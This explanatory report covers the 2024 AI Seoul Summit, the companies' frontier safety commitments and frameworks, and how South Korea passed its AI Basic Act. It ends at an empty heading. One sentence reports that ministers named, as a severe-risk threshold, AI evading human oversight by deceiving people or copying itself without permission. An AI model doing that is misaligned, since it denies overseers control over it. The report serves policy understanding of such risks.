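# The AI Seoul Summit of May 2024 and South Korea's AI Basic Act

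## South Korea's unfinished AI bill before the summit

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of national leaders and ministers on artificial intelligence, on 21 and 22 May 2024. Governments and companies agreed to non-binding texts on the safety of the most advanced AI models. On 26 December 2024, South Korea's parliament, the National Assembly, passed the AI Basic Act, a framework law that promotes the country's AI industry and places some duties on it. The Act took effect on 22 January 2026.

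The AI Basic Act passed seven months after the summit, but work on it had begun years earlier. Members of the National Assembly had been introducing AI bills since July 2020. When the summit opened, a text merged from seven of those bills had been pending for over a year, and about a week of the parliamentary term remained.

### How a bill passes, and how it lapses

Both the government and members of the Assembly can introduce bills, though a member needs nine colleagues to sign. The Speaker sends each bill to the standing committee for its subject. AI bills go to the Science, ICT, Broadcasting and Communications Committee (the Science Committee), which oversees the Ministry of Science and ICT (the Science Ministry). The committee holds a general debate, hands the bill to a subcommittee for detailed work, and then votes on the bill the subcommittee returns. Next, the Legislation and Judiciary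 Committee checks the text against the constitution and other statutes and corrects the wording. Since 2021 the National Assembly Act has expressly barred it from going beyond that. The full Assembly (the plenary) then holds the final vote.

The standing committee makes most of the real decisions on a bill. According to the government's handbook on law-making, 법제처's *2026년도 법제업무편람* (2026), bills that clear that stage rarely meet objections in the plenary. The handbook also describes a procedure that matters for the AI law, in which the committee can combine several pending bills on one subject into a single "committee alternative". The alternative goes forward in the chair's name, and the original bills are dropped.

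A bill can move through the National Assembly quickly. The later AI Basic Act took thirty days from its first committee vote to its plenary vote. According to OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Science Committee voted on it on 26 November 2024, the Legislation and Judiciary Committee on 17 December, and the plenary on 26 December.

Any bill not passed by the end of a National Assembly's term lapses, whatever stage it has reached. The 21st Assembly's term ended on 29 May 2024, and the next Assembly had to start again from the proposal stage, as Asia Economy's *Farewell 21st National Assembly... K-Chips and AI Bills Also Disappear* reported.

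### The first attempt

The early bills grew out of industrial policy. In December 2019 the government published a National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence, which *South Korea's Evolving AI Regulations* (Lee, 2025) describes as an effort to catch up with the United States and Europe and to make South Korea the world's third most digitally competitive nation by 2030. A month earlier, an independent lawmaker had proposed an act to promote the AI industry. The National Human Rights Commission responded that any such law should also protect people against discrimination and surveillance (Park, *Human Rights Commission Urges Inclusion of Human Rights Protection in AI Legislation*). The disagreement over whether a law promoting the industry should also restrain it continued in later debates.

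More AI bills followed after July 2020. Accounts of what happened to them differ, and the Assembly's research service is the best guide. Its brief of 4 July 2023, *인공지능의 FATE(공정성·책임성·투명성·윤리의식)를 위한 입법 논의 동향과 시사점* (박, 2023), lists seven bills by seven sponsors. Four had titles about fostering or promoting AI or its industry, and another was titled as a law on "algorithms and artificial intelligence". According to the brief, in February 2023 the Science Committee's bill-review subcommittee approved a text merging all seven, the Act on Fostering the AI Industry and Establishing a Foundation for Trust.

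Digital Policy Alert's *Introduced Act Fostering the AI Industry*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, gives the exact date, 14 February 2023, but records the bill as passed by the whole Science Committee. The research service, which is better placed to know, reports approval only by the subcommittee. A vote of the full committee would have sent the bill on to the Legislation and Judiciary Committee, whereas subcommittee approval left it in the Science Committee, at the stage where most bills are decided.

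Two articles in the Korean newspaper Asia Economy, *AI Basic Act and Dangun Law Repeal Bills Also Fail* and *AI Basic Act and Mobile Phone Subsidy Law Abolition Bill*, give a third date for the bill's proposal, December 2022. This date probably comes from bill number 18726, whose title is almost identical to that of the merged text. Shin & Kim's *인공지능 관련 주요 법안 발의현황 및 정책 동향* (2023), a law firm's survey of pending AI legislation, dates that bill to 7 December 2022. So the effort began in July 2020, one late bill followed in December 2022, and the merged bill took shape in February 2023.

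The merged bill aimed mostly to promote AI. It provided for a national "Basic Plan for AI", an AI committee to steer development, a government body to promote the industry, and support for research and development. It also gave ethical principles for AI a basis in law. Under a rule usually shortened in Korea to "allow first, regulate later", companies could develop AI technology and put it on the market without permission, and the state would step in only if a problem appeared.

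### "Allow first, regulate later"

The rule had been government policy since the 2019 strategy, and civic groups had disliked it for about as long. On 24 May 2021, 120 organisations issued a joint declaration asking instead for a law that provided for a national AI supervisor, risk assessment, transparency, and redress for injured people. Oh Byoung-il, president of the digital-rights network Jinbonet, made their case against the merged bill in an article for APC, an international association of such groups. Oh wrote that the bill did not require providers to control the risks of their systems, set no penalties, and offered no remedy to people harmed by AI.

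The first of those charges looks too strong. Bill 18726 required providers of AI in high-risk areas to notify users beforehand and to take measures to make their systems reliable, as Shin & Kim note, and Digital Policy Alert says the merged text also imposed "trust" requirements on certain systems. The charge that the bill had no penalties to enforce these duties stands. The Science Ministry defended the omission on the ground that "excessive regulation may stifle the development of the industry", a defence the critics quoted in a joint statement, Minbyun's *인공지능의 위험성으로부터 시민의 안전과 인권을 보호하기 위한 견고한 국제규범을 마련할 것을* (2024).

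They could point to two cases. The chatbot Lee Luda, launched in December 2020, produced abuse aimed at women, disabled people and sexual minorities, and its makers had trained it on private chat logs without the users' consent. The data-protection regulator punished the company. In February 2023, the month the subcommittee approved the bill, the Fair Trade Commission fined Kakao, the country's dominant messaging company, for rigging its taxi-dispatch algorithm to favour its own cabs. A defender of the rule could also find some support in both cases, because regulators had been able to punish the companies under existing law.

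Recruitment is the harder case for the defenders. Korean companies and public bodies had begun screening job applicants with AI, and Oh reports that they had neither verified the systems' risks or performance nor kept any data that would let others do so. No statute required them to check for bias in advance or to keep records for tracing faults later. A rule that applies only after a problem appears works only if someone can see the problem, and a rejected applicant generally cannot. The objection that such a rule acts too late seems to me the critics' best, because it depends only on AI's failures being hard to notice, not on AI being unusually dangerous.

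The other side argued mainly from competition. According to Oh's summary, industry, sympathetic experts and the conservative press said that the European Union was regulating AI because it had fallen behind in building it, and that South Korea, with Naver and Kakao developing large models, had no reason to hurry. Shin & Kim found a related worry inside the government that, with the United States and China ahead, a law built around regulation might threaten the country's "AI sovereignty". These arguments are somewhat inconsistent, since one treats being behind as Europe's reason to regulate and the other treats it as South Korea's reason not to. The underlying concern is still real, because few countries have domestic firms that can compete in this market, and rules that a large American company absorbs easily may be a heavier burden for a smaller Korean one.

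Some public officials did not share the ministry's position. On 28 February 2023, two weeks after the subcommittee's vote, a rival AI liability bill was introduced in the Assembly, with duties for AI businesses and for those who use high-risk systems. That June the head of the Personal Information Protection Commission, Ko Hak-soo, called for regulation graded by risk. The research service took an intermediate position in its brief. It saw a social consensus forming that AI needed some regulation, and favoured internal checks on data and security and an obligation to assess and reduce risks. But it wanted these controls introduced in stages, because nobody could predict how the technology would develop, and it warned that they would achieve little unless the government acquired the capacity to test systems, investigate and enforce.

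None of this moved the merged bill forward. The civic groups' opposition is a plausible but unproven cause of the delay. Asia Economy called their resistance to the rule strong and expected it to return in the next Assembly.

### Bletchley Park and the choice of a co-host

While the bill was pending, South Korea's government took on an international role in AI safety. On 1 and 2 November 2023, the United Kingdom held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Ministers from 28 countries attended, along with company heads such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk and researchers such as Yoshua Bengio. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, each presented plans for a national institute to study AI safety. South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, joined by video and presented his government's Digital Bill of Rights, a charter of principles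 for the digital age.

South Korea left Bletchley as co-host of the next meeting. The fullest Korean account, the Ministry of Science and ICT's *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance* (2023), presents the role as recognition of the country's standing in large-scale AI but does not explain who proposed it or why. The role was modest on paper. The ministry described a "mini virtual summit", to be held by teleconference six months later, that would review progress since Bletchley and prepare the agenda for the second full summit.

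Hosting the Seoul summit did not, at this point, change what the government wanted from its own AI law. In bilateral meetings at Bletchley, the Korean delegation said it favoured minimal regulation so as not to hold back the industry, which was also the reasoning behind "allow first, regulate later". The science minister, Lee Jong-ho, promised "careful deliberation" on topics raised at Bletchley, such as a framework for testing AI safety and research institutes devoted to it. These institutional ideas were the only new element, as the merged bill's known provisions had centred on a promotion body, a steering committee and a plan.

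### The last weeks of the 21st Assembly

South Korea elected a new Assembly in April 2024. Only one of the seven lawmakers behind the original bills, Min Hyung-bae of the Democratic Party, won a seat, so if the bill lapsed, it would also lose nearly all its sponsors.

By then the Science Ministry was gathering support from outside parliament. On 4 April it announced an AI Strategy High-Level Council, which according to Digital Policy Alert had members from government and the private sector and oversaw six subcommittees. The legal subcommittee, with 20 members from universities, law practice and industry, first met on 16 April at the Korea Press Center in Seoul. Oh Byung-chul, a law professor at Yonsei University, explained the European Union's AI Act to them, which sorts AI systems into four levels of risk and has separate rules for general-purpose models.

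In the discussion afterwards, participants said that South Korea, unlike the EU, had an AI industry of its own and needed its own rules. They also asked the Assembly to pass the pending bill before the session ended, so that companies would know what to expect and could invest, according to Asia Economy's *Ministry of Science and ICT Discusses AI Laws and Regulations*. The panel was part of a council that the ministry had set up, its reported membership included no civic groups, and it endorsed a bill that the ministry already wanted. The discussion is therefore useful evidence of what business-minded lawyers and companies thought, but weak evidence of any wider demand. It does show that, five weeks before the summit, some people were arguing for passing the bill quickly in order to encourage investment.

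There was just enough time to meet the request. Forty-three days of the term remained, and the eventual Act took only thirty to get from the Science Committee's vote through the plenary. But the bill's supporters could not force it through in that time, so they needed the parties to agree. The Assembly's fast-track procedure for bills stuck in committee takes a three-fifths vote to start, then allows the standing committee up to 180 days and the Legislation and Judiciary Committee another 90.

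The bill's opponents had turned their attention from the 21st National Assembly to the 22nd. Oh had written before the election that the 21st was unlikely to debate the AI bills fully, and that civic groups would take a draft of their own to its successor. On 20 May, the day before the summit opened, six organisations, among them Jinbonet, People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy and the digital committee of the lawyers' association Minbyun, published their joint statement. They welcomed the summit's purpose but complained that the government had not properly disclosed who would take part and had not invited the groups that criticised its AI policy, although "inclusion" was one of the summit's themes. They accused the Science Ministry of contradicting itself by warning against deepfakes while defending a bill without penalties. With that bill still pending, they called on the 22nd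 National Assembly, due to convene ten days later, to write a law that would actually regulate AI.

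## What governments and companies agreed in Seoul

The AI Seoul Summit produced five texts in two days, three signed by governments and two by companies. None is a treaty or provides for a regulator, inspections or penalties, so a signatory that breaks its commitments risks little beyond damage to its reputation.

| Text | Date (2024) | Signatories | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration | 21 May | Leaders of ten countries and the EU | Shared aims for governing AI |
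| Seoul Statement of Intent | 21 May | The same leaders | Cooperation in the science of AI safety |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 21 May | 16 companies, later 20 | Severe risks from the most advanced models |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May | Ministers of 27 countries, and the EU | Severe-risk thresholds, innovation, inclusion |
| Seoul AI Business Pledge | 22 May | 14 companies, later 15 | Responsible development, investment, access |

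### The three government texts

President Yoon and Prime Minister Sunak chaired the leaders' session by video. Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, the United States and the European Union joined the two hosts in adopting the Seoul Declaration. In it, the leaders agreed that countries' rules for AI should be compatible and "risk-based", or graded by risk. They also endorsed existing work elsewhere, such as the Hiroshima Process code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains all three government texts.

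The Seoul Statement of Intent, an annex to the Declaration, concerns the public institutes that study and test AI models. The leaders declared a "shared ambition" to build an international network for the science of AI safety. They listed joint steps the institutes might take, including sharing information about models' capabilities and risks, monitoring incidents and building common tests. The list begins "these steps may include", so the leaders did not commit to any particular one.

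The Ministerial Statement has more signatories, including India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia, and is more specific about danger. The ministers named two abilities that could make a model a severe risk: giving meaningful help to non-state groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without precautions. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France in February 2025.

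The UK government described this plan in firmer terms than the ministers had used. Its *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* said that countries had agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds. The ministers had written that they "plan to collaborate", with "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration". They set no numerical thresholds and did not promise to adopt any.

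China had signed the declaration at Bletchley Park but signed none of the government texts in Seoul. Its officials attended in person and, according to the UK government, took part in the ministers' discussion of AI safety. The official list of ministerial signatories omits China, as does the law firm Freshfields' summary, *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, and no Chinese company is on the Business Pledge's list. However, the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* reports that Chinese representatives and companies signed ministerial and business statements. The confusion may have arisen because a Chinese company, Zhipu.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. China signed again at the next summit, in Paris, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British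 AI regulation.

### From safety to innovation and inclusion

The Bletchley meeting had been about safety. In Seoul, the leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals", and the ministers gave each a section of their statement. Yoon's office presented the wider scope as an achievement. Asia Business Daily's *President Yoon* reported the office's claim that the summit had become the only forum where national leaders discussed AI governance as a whole. Yoon told the leaders they had to balance AI's risks and opportunities.

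The ministers encouraged low-power AI chips and energy-efficient data centres, a new theme that the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada traces to South Korea's own plans for AI and semiconductors. They also promised to support easier access to AI resources for small companies, start-ups and universities. On inclusion, they promised to promote AI education and to share the benefits of AI with developing countries and vulnerable groups.

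The Seoul AI Business Pledge applied the same three themes to companies. Six of its 14 original signatories were Korean: Kakao, KT, LG AI Research, Naver, Samsung Electronics and SK Telecom. The others included Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Cisco joined in August 2024. The signatories promised internal risk management, continued investment in advanced models, help for smaller firms and services for "socially vulnerable groups". The full text, in "The World and Japan" Database's *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), has no deadline or measure of success, and a company could keep most of the pledge by continuing its existing business.

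### What the texts ask of national governments

Several passages in the government texts concern domestic policy. In the Declaration, the leaders supported "existing and ongoing efforts" to create or expand AI safety institutes, research programmes and supervisory bodies (paragraph 4), and advocated "policy and governance frameworks, including risk-based approaches" (paragraph 6). The ministers recognised their role in establishing frameworks to manage the risks of frontier AI (paragraph 1.2) and planned to have their institutes share testing methods and data (paragraph 1.6).

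Paragraph 2.1 of the Ministerial Statement comes closest to legislation. In it, the ministers recognised that governments should "consider" frameworks, including "legal and institutional" ones. The paragraph is in the section on innovation, and its examples are protections for personal data, copyright and other intellectual property.

None of these five passages requires a country to pass a law. A government could act on all of them by issuing guidelines and funding a research institute, and Yoon told the leaders' session that South Korea would work to set up such an institute. The texts also do not favour one kind of AI law over another. The Science Ministry could cite the passages on innovation to support "allow first, regulate later", and the civic groups that wanted a stricter law could cite those on risk and oversight.

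### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

The companies' promises were more exact. Sixteen signed on 21 May: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. The Commitments apply only to frontier AI, which the companies defined as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The text, as the policy archive AGORA reproduces it in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), requires each company to do the following:

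1. Assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them, and check how close its models have come.
3. Explain what precautions will keep the risk within those thresholds. Examples are changing how the model behaves and protecting its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.
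4. Decide in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold. If no precautions can keep the risk below it, the company must not develop or deploy the model at all.
5. Publish a safety framework on severe risks before the summit in France.

Anthropic's policy, which is older than the Commitments, shows how such a scheme works in practice. One of its thresholds concerns models that could help people with modest resources and expertise make chemical or biological weapons. Models that may have reached this threshold need stricter protection against theft and misuse, including programs called classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic (2026) reports that it put these safeguards into effect for the relevant models in May 2025.

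Under the Commitments, each company chooses its own thresholds, with advice from its home government only "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. It may withhold information from the public if disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society, but it should still share more detail with trusted bodies such as its government.

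Critics raised these problems at once. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada said the summit's agreements were voluntary and lacked specific criteria for assessing safety. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the companies' promise to halt dangerous models but said that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany it. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cited a discouraging precedent. Four leading developers had agreed at Bletchley to let the UK's AI Safety Institute test their models before release, but Politico had reported in April 2024 that three of them had not yet given it access.

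Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and whether voluntary ones were enough given that record. A spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves", called the Commitments "a historic first" and said they set a precedent for global standards. These claims had some basis, since American, European, Emirati, Korean and Chinese companies had all accepted the same terms. But the spokesperson gave no date for binding rules and did not address the missing access.

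### Who published a framework

Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined on 7 February 2025, just before the deadline (MLex, 2025). This brought the number of signatories to twenty. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba did not join.

By December 2025, twelve of the twenty companies had published a framework for severe risks. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, names six that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. METR lists IBM and Samsung separately because IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung's framework dealt with AI on its own devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts those two as failures, for a total of eight.

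Of the twelve companies with frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had theirs before the summit, and the Commitments drew on them. Seoul therefore prompted at most nine companies to write a policy. That is still a substantial result for a promise with no penalty for breaking it, particularly as several of the nine, such as Cohere and Naver, are far smaller than the leading American companies.

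The two Korean signatories responded differently. Naver had a framework by August 2024, six months ahead of the deadline (Naver, 2024). It covered misuse and the loss of human control over AI, which Naver described as "severe disempowerment of the human species". Naver planned to evaluate its most capable systems every three months, or sooner if their performance rose sixfold, and to use the amount of computing behind a system as one sign of its capability. For misuse, it used a matrix based on how people would use a system and whether the system needed safety guardrails.

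In 2026, Naver replaced this framework with a "service-centered" version aimed at the risks of AI inside its products. Naver cited the AI Basic Act taking effect as one reason for the change. It applies the new version by reviewing each service internally from design to launch, according to Edaily, a Korean news outlet.

Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* is a poor match for the Commitments, in which the company promised to publish a framework "focused on severe risks". It covers AI that runs on consumer electronics and addresses privacy, reliability and malicious attacks. Samsung's *AI Ethics* presents the framework as fulfilling the Business Pledge, a much looser text. Samsung could argue that it has no frontier models for the Commitments to cover, but it still signed them. The four other Korean companies in the Business Pledge (Kakao, KT, LG AI Research and SK Telecom) never signed the Commitments,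 so Naver is the only Korean developer that has both made the promise and published the kind of framework it called for.

### How good the frameworks are

Publication is the easiest part of the Commitments to check. The watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) assessed the other parts soon after the deadline. It found that ten of the original 16 signatories had failed to fulfil at least one part, and it gave six of them an F. Anthropic earned the highest grade, a B-minus. The group considered the thresholds vague even in the better policies.

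A more detailed study by researchers at SaferAI, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), reached a similar result. It scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, with more credit for firm commitments than for phrases like "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%, and Naver scored 10%.

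Low scores are partly to be expected, because the benchmark was deliberately demanding and the industry has only just begun to write such policies. Even so, Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, which the second Seoul promise covered. Many had used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Critics had complained of missing criteria in May 2024, and most companies had not supplied them eighteen months later.

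The scores have some limits as evidence. SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which it ranked third. The study also graded only written policies, and a company may do more or less than its policy requires. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's testing, although its framework promised to share evaluation results.

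Mistral and Zhipu.ai, now named Z.ai, still had no published framework by June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index covered seven of the signatories and used evidence up to 3 June.

### The promise to stop

In the strongest of the Commitments, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. Anthropic's policy had contained a similar promise from 2023 until the company dropped it on 24 February 2026.

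Anthropic gave several reasons. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it could not show from the tests that the risk was high. Governments had moved slowly. One company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards that more capable models would need, such as security against the most capable state hackers. Anthropic also argued that if it paused alone, less careful competitors would take the lead. In its new policy, Anthropic separates the precautions it will take whatever others do from those it recommends to the whole industry, and promises to publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

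In the commentary *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, two researchers at the policy institute GovAI, judged the change more favourably than they had at first. They thought it was better for the company to be honest about a commitment than to retain one it would not honour, and they valued the new reports. They also noted that the old pledge was weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its precautions if a competitor passed the same threshold without equivalent precautions. Still, they thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worried that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

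The Seoul text has no exception for what competitors do, so even the old footnote was looser than the promise Anthropic signed in May 2024. The new policy is further from that promise. The Commitments do allow signatories to change their approach if they publicly explain why, and Anthropic explained its change at length. But that clause covers changes in how a company meets the Commitments, and it is hard to read as permission to give one up.

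The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making the pledges depend on what competitors did. All four companies had signed the Seoul commitments.

Companies have kept making voluntary promises. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with the White House on a plan that includes independent audits (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In November, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call, a French initiative, and promised mechanisms for shutting systems down. The French safety group CeSIA objected that the initiative lacked enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

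Legislators outside Korea have done more to make the Seoul promises enforceable. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most powerful models can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. The code requires them to give regulators a safety framework. Mistral has signed it, so the company must give the EU's AI Office the kind of document it never published after Seoul. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework.

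## How far the summit moved the National Assembly

No government promised in Seoul to pass an AI law, so any pressure the summit put on the National Assembly had to be political. The summit probably affected one part of the law, its provisions on a safety institute, because President Yoon made promises there that he needed the Assembly to carry out. There is little evidence that the Science Ministry and its allies used the summit as a deadline so they could show foreign guests a finished law, or that lawmakers were embarrassed that the host of an AI safety summit had no AI law.

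### The summit as a deadline

In April 2024, Asia Economy's *AI Framework Law Must Be Hastened for Global Competition* reported that the AI bill was stuck and that the coming summit "could be a turning point", but it did not predict a vote before the summit. It quoted Kim Myung-joo, president of the International Artificial Intelligence Ethics Association, who thought that Britain after Brexit and South Korea were both caught between European and American rules, so the two hosts could align their approaches. Most of the article was about the European market. Kim warned that Korean companies might have to rebuild their AI to meet foreign rules or be shut out.

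If supporters of the bill had seen the summit as a deadline, they would probably have said so in the weeks before it. Two calls for action from that period were instead tied to the end of the Assembly's term on 29 May. Daum News' *Legislature still sitting on the AI Basic Act* (2024), an editorial from the Korea JoongAng Daily, appeared on 8 May, thirteen days before the summit opened. It blamed "partisan battles" for the delay and compared South Korea with the United States, the EU and Japan, which planned to discuss a legal framework that same month. It warned that the term was about to end but did not mention the summit, which would have been an obvious reason to hurry. The Science Ministry's legal panel had also asked in April for a vote within the session.

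The summit closed on 22 May with the AI bill still in committee. Asia Economy reported that the bill never reached the floor at the Assembly's last plenary on 28 May because major committees had not met. The bill lapsed the next day, a week after the summit.

A bill to raise the penalties for leaking industrial technology lapsed along with the AI bill, although the parties had few disagreements over it and it needed little more than a meeting of the Legislation and Judiciary Committee. The AI bill's lapse is therefore poor evidence that the Assembly opposed an AI law. But it counts against the deadline theory, because the summit did not create enough urgency even to get the necessary committees to meet.

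There was also a dispute over the bill itself. Kyoungsic Min, a privacy lawyer interviewed by Andrews in *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation*, said that worries about generative AI and deepfakes had blocked the first attempt. Both explanations can be true, since the dispute could have held the bill in committee for fifteen months, and the lack of meetings then ended its chances.

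### Hosting without a law

The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada saw a contrast between South Korea's role as host and its record at home. It called the country's trouble in passing a law "a sobering reminder" of how hard it is to turn pledges into action. It said the bill's failure had left a "legislative vacuum" and cast doubt on Yoon's aim of making South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers.

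However, the foundation wrongly placed the bill's failure before the summit. The bill was still pending when the leaders met. If it had failed first, lawmakers would have hosted the summit with a recent defeat to make up for. Instead, they let it lapse a week after the summit, which suggests they felt little embarrassment.

The Korean press did not connect the bill's lapse to the summit. Asia Economy published two reports on the lapse, and neither mentioned the summit that Seoul had just hosted. The newspaper quoted an industry insider who feared that later regulations could force companies to shut down services they had already launched.

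The civic groups behind the joint statement of 20 May linked the summit to the legislation to ask for a stricter law than the pending bill. They continued to lobby the new Assembly, and on 31 October four of them submitted a detailed opinion on the 11 bills then pending, following an earlier one in July (Minbyun was among the signatories). The law that the Assembly passed differed from the one they had asked for.

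### The president's promise

Yoon told the leaders' session that South Korea would work to set up an AI safety institute. Yoo, Noh and colleagues at the Software Policy and Research Institute write that the government made this plan official at the summit. Some of the bills introduced afterwards provided for an "Artificial Intelligence Safety Research Institute" under the Science Ministry. The known provisions of the old bill did not include such a body.

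In *Latest Legislative Trends in Korea Regarding AI* (2024), a survey of the bills pending in late October, the law firm Lee & Ko described the institute clauses as in line with the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul Declaration and the Seoul Statement of Intent. This is the best evidence that the summit influenced the law, but it concerns only one provision, which only some of the bills contained. Lee & Ko did not claim that the summit had caused lawmakers to add it.

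The government did not need a law to keep Yoon's promise, either. It opened the institute in November 2024, a month before the Act passed. It had also set up a presidential committee on AI before the Act gave that committee a basis in statute. Yoon launched the committee on 26 September, as the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Declaration of a "National All-Out Effort" by the Public and Private Sectors* (2024) records. Yoon's promise therefore explains why lawmakers would put an institute into an AI law much better than it explains why they passed one.

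Yoon was also in a weak position to press the Assembly. The opposition Democratic Party held a majority before and after the April election, and the Assembly had impeached him before its final vote on the Act.

### From the lapse to the final vote

The 22nd National Assembly convened on 30 May, and the first new AI bill was introduced the next day. The Korea Economic Institute's *Timeline of the South Korean Government's AI Efforts* lists this bill and another from 17 June as bills that the Assembly "advances", but they had only been introduced. Their titles match bills by Ahn Cheol-soo and Jeong Jeom-sig of the ruling People Power Party. Democratic Party members soon introduced their own, including Min Hyung-bae, who had also sponsored an AI bill in the previous Assembly.

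There were six bills by early August and 19 by November. Twelve of the 19 came from the opposition, five from the ruling party and two from both, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024). Lee & Ko found that the new bills had much the same basic structure as the old ones, so their sponsors could begin from existing drafts. The quick start may owe more to those drafts than to the summit.

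The Science Committee held its first hearing on the bills on 24 September. The ruling party stressed promoting the industry and the opposition stressed safety and trust, as The Korea Times' *First public hearing on AI law held in National Assembly* reported. Yoo Seung-ik of People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy said the law would need effective enforcement. Bae Kyung-hoon of LG AI Research preferred minimal standards that the Assembly could amend later, and many other participants also wanted to leave the details to separate rules. The committee's chair, Choi Min-hee of the Democratic Party, called for merging the bills into one.

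One of the hardest questions was whether to ban any uses of AI outright. Of the 11 bills that Lee & Ko surveyed, only one, by the Democratic Party's Kwon Chil-seung, had a category of "prohibited AI". The category covered AI that seriously threatened human dignity, peace or safety, but the bill left the specific types to a government decree. It allowed exceptions for purposes such as searching for missing children or preventing terrorist attacks.

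On 13 November the two main parties' policy chiefs agreed to pass an AI law. Eight days later, the Science Committee's subcommittee approved a text merging all 19 bills. Asia Economy reported that the text left out the prohibited category because industry feared excessive regulation. It did place duties on operators of "high-impact AI", meaning systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights.

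Civic groups objected to the missing bans. Lee Hae-min, the opposition lawmaker who had proposed the term "high-impact AI", replied in Asia Economy's *Rep. Lee Haemin, who proposed 'High-Impact AI', says "Regulation must be practical"* that "you cannot regulate imagination" and that later laws could deal with particular fields. The point about imagination was a fair complaint about Kwon's bill, which did not name the practices it would ban. It is a weak argument against bans in general, since the EU had already prohibited specific practices, such as using AI to manipulate people subconsciously.

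The full Science Committee approved the merged bill on 26 November, by a unanimous vote according to Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). On 3 December, Yoon declared martial law. The Assembly voted to end it within hours and impeached Yoon on 14 December. The crisis stalled the AI bill, and between those two votes the science minister, Yoo Sang-im, told reporters that it "needs to be passed quickly for the country", according to Asia Economy's *Minister of Science and Technology Yusangim* (2024).

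The Legislation and Judiciary Committee took up the bill on 17 December. Asia Economy's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* describes three objections:

- Kim Yong-min of the Democratic Party attacked the exemption for AI used in defence or national security. The bill left its scope to a presidential decree, which Kim said could exclude almost anything. Kim asked whether the exemption would cover the tracking of lawmakers' locations during the martial law crisis. Yoo replied that separate legislation could deal with defence.
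- Park Jun-tae of the People Power Party objected that the merged text let the Science Ministry investigate suspected violations, a power Park said the original bills had not contained. The power stayed in the Act.
- A Culture Ministry official wanted developers of generative AI to disclose a list of their training data. Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party answered that the bill already deferred to special provisions in other laws. Yoo said the government had settled the question that morning and that the official had bypassed the proper chain of command.

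The committee's members had agreed on the need to legislate promptly, and they approved the bill the same day. It passed the plenary vote on 26 December with 260 in favour, one against and three abstentions, according to Asia Economy's *Passage of AI Basic Act and Abolition of Dantong Act*.

### The reasons lawmakers and the ministry gave

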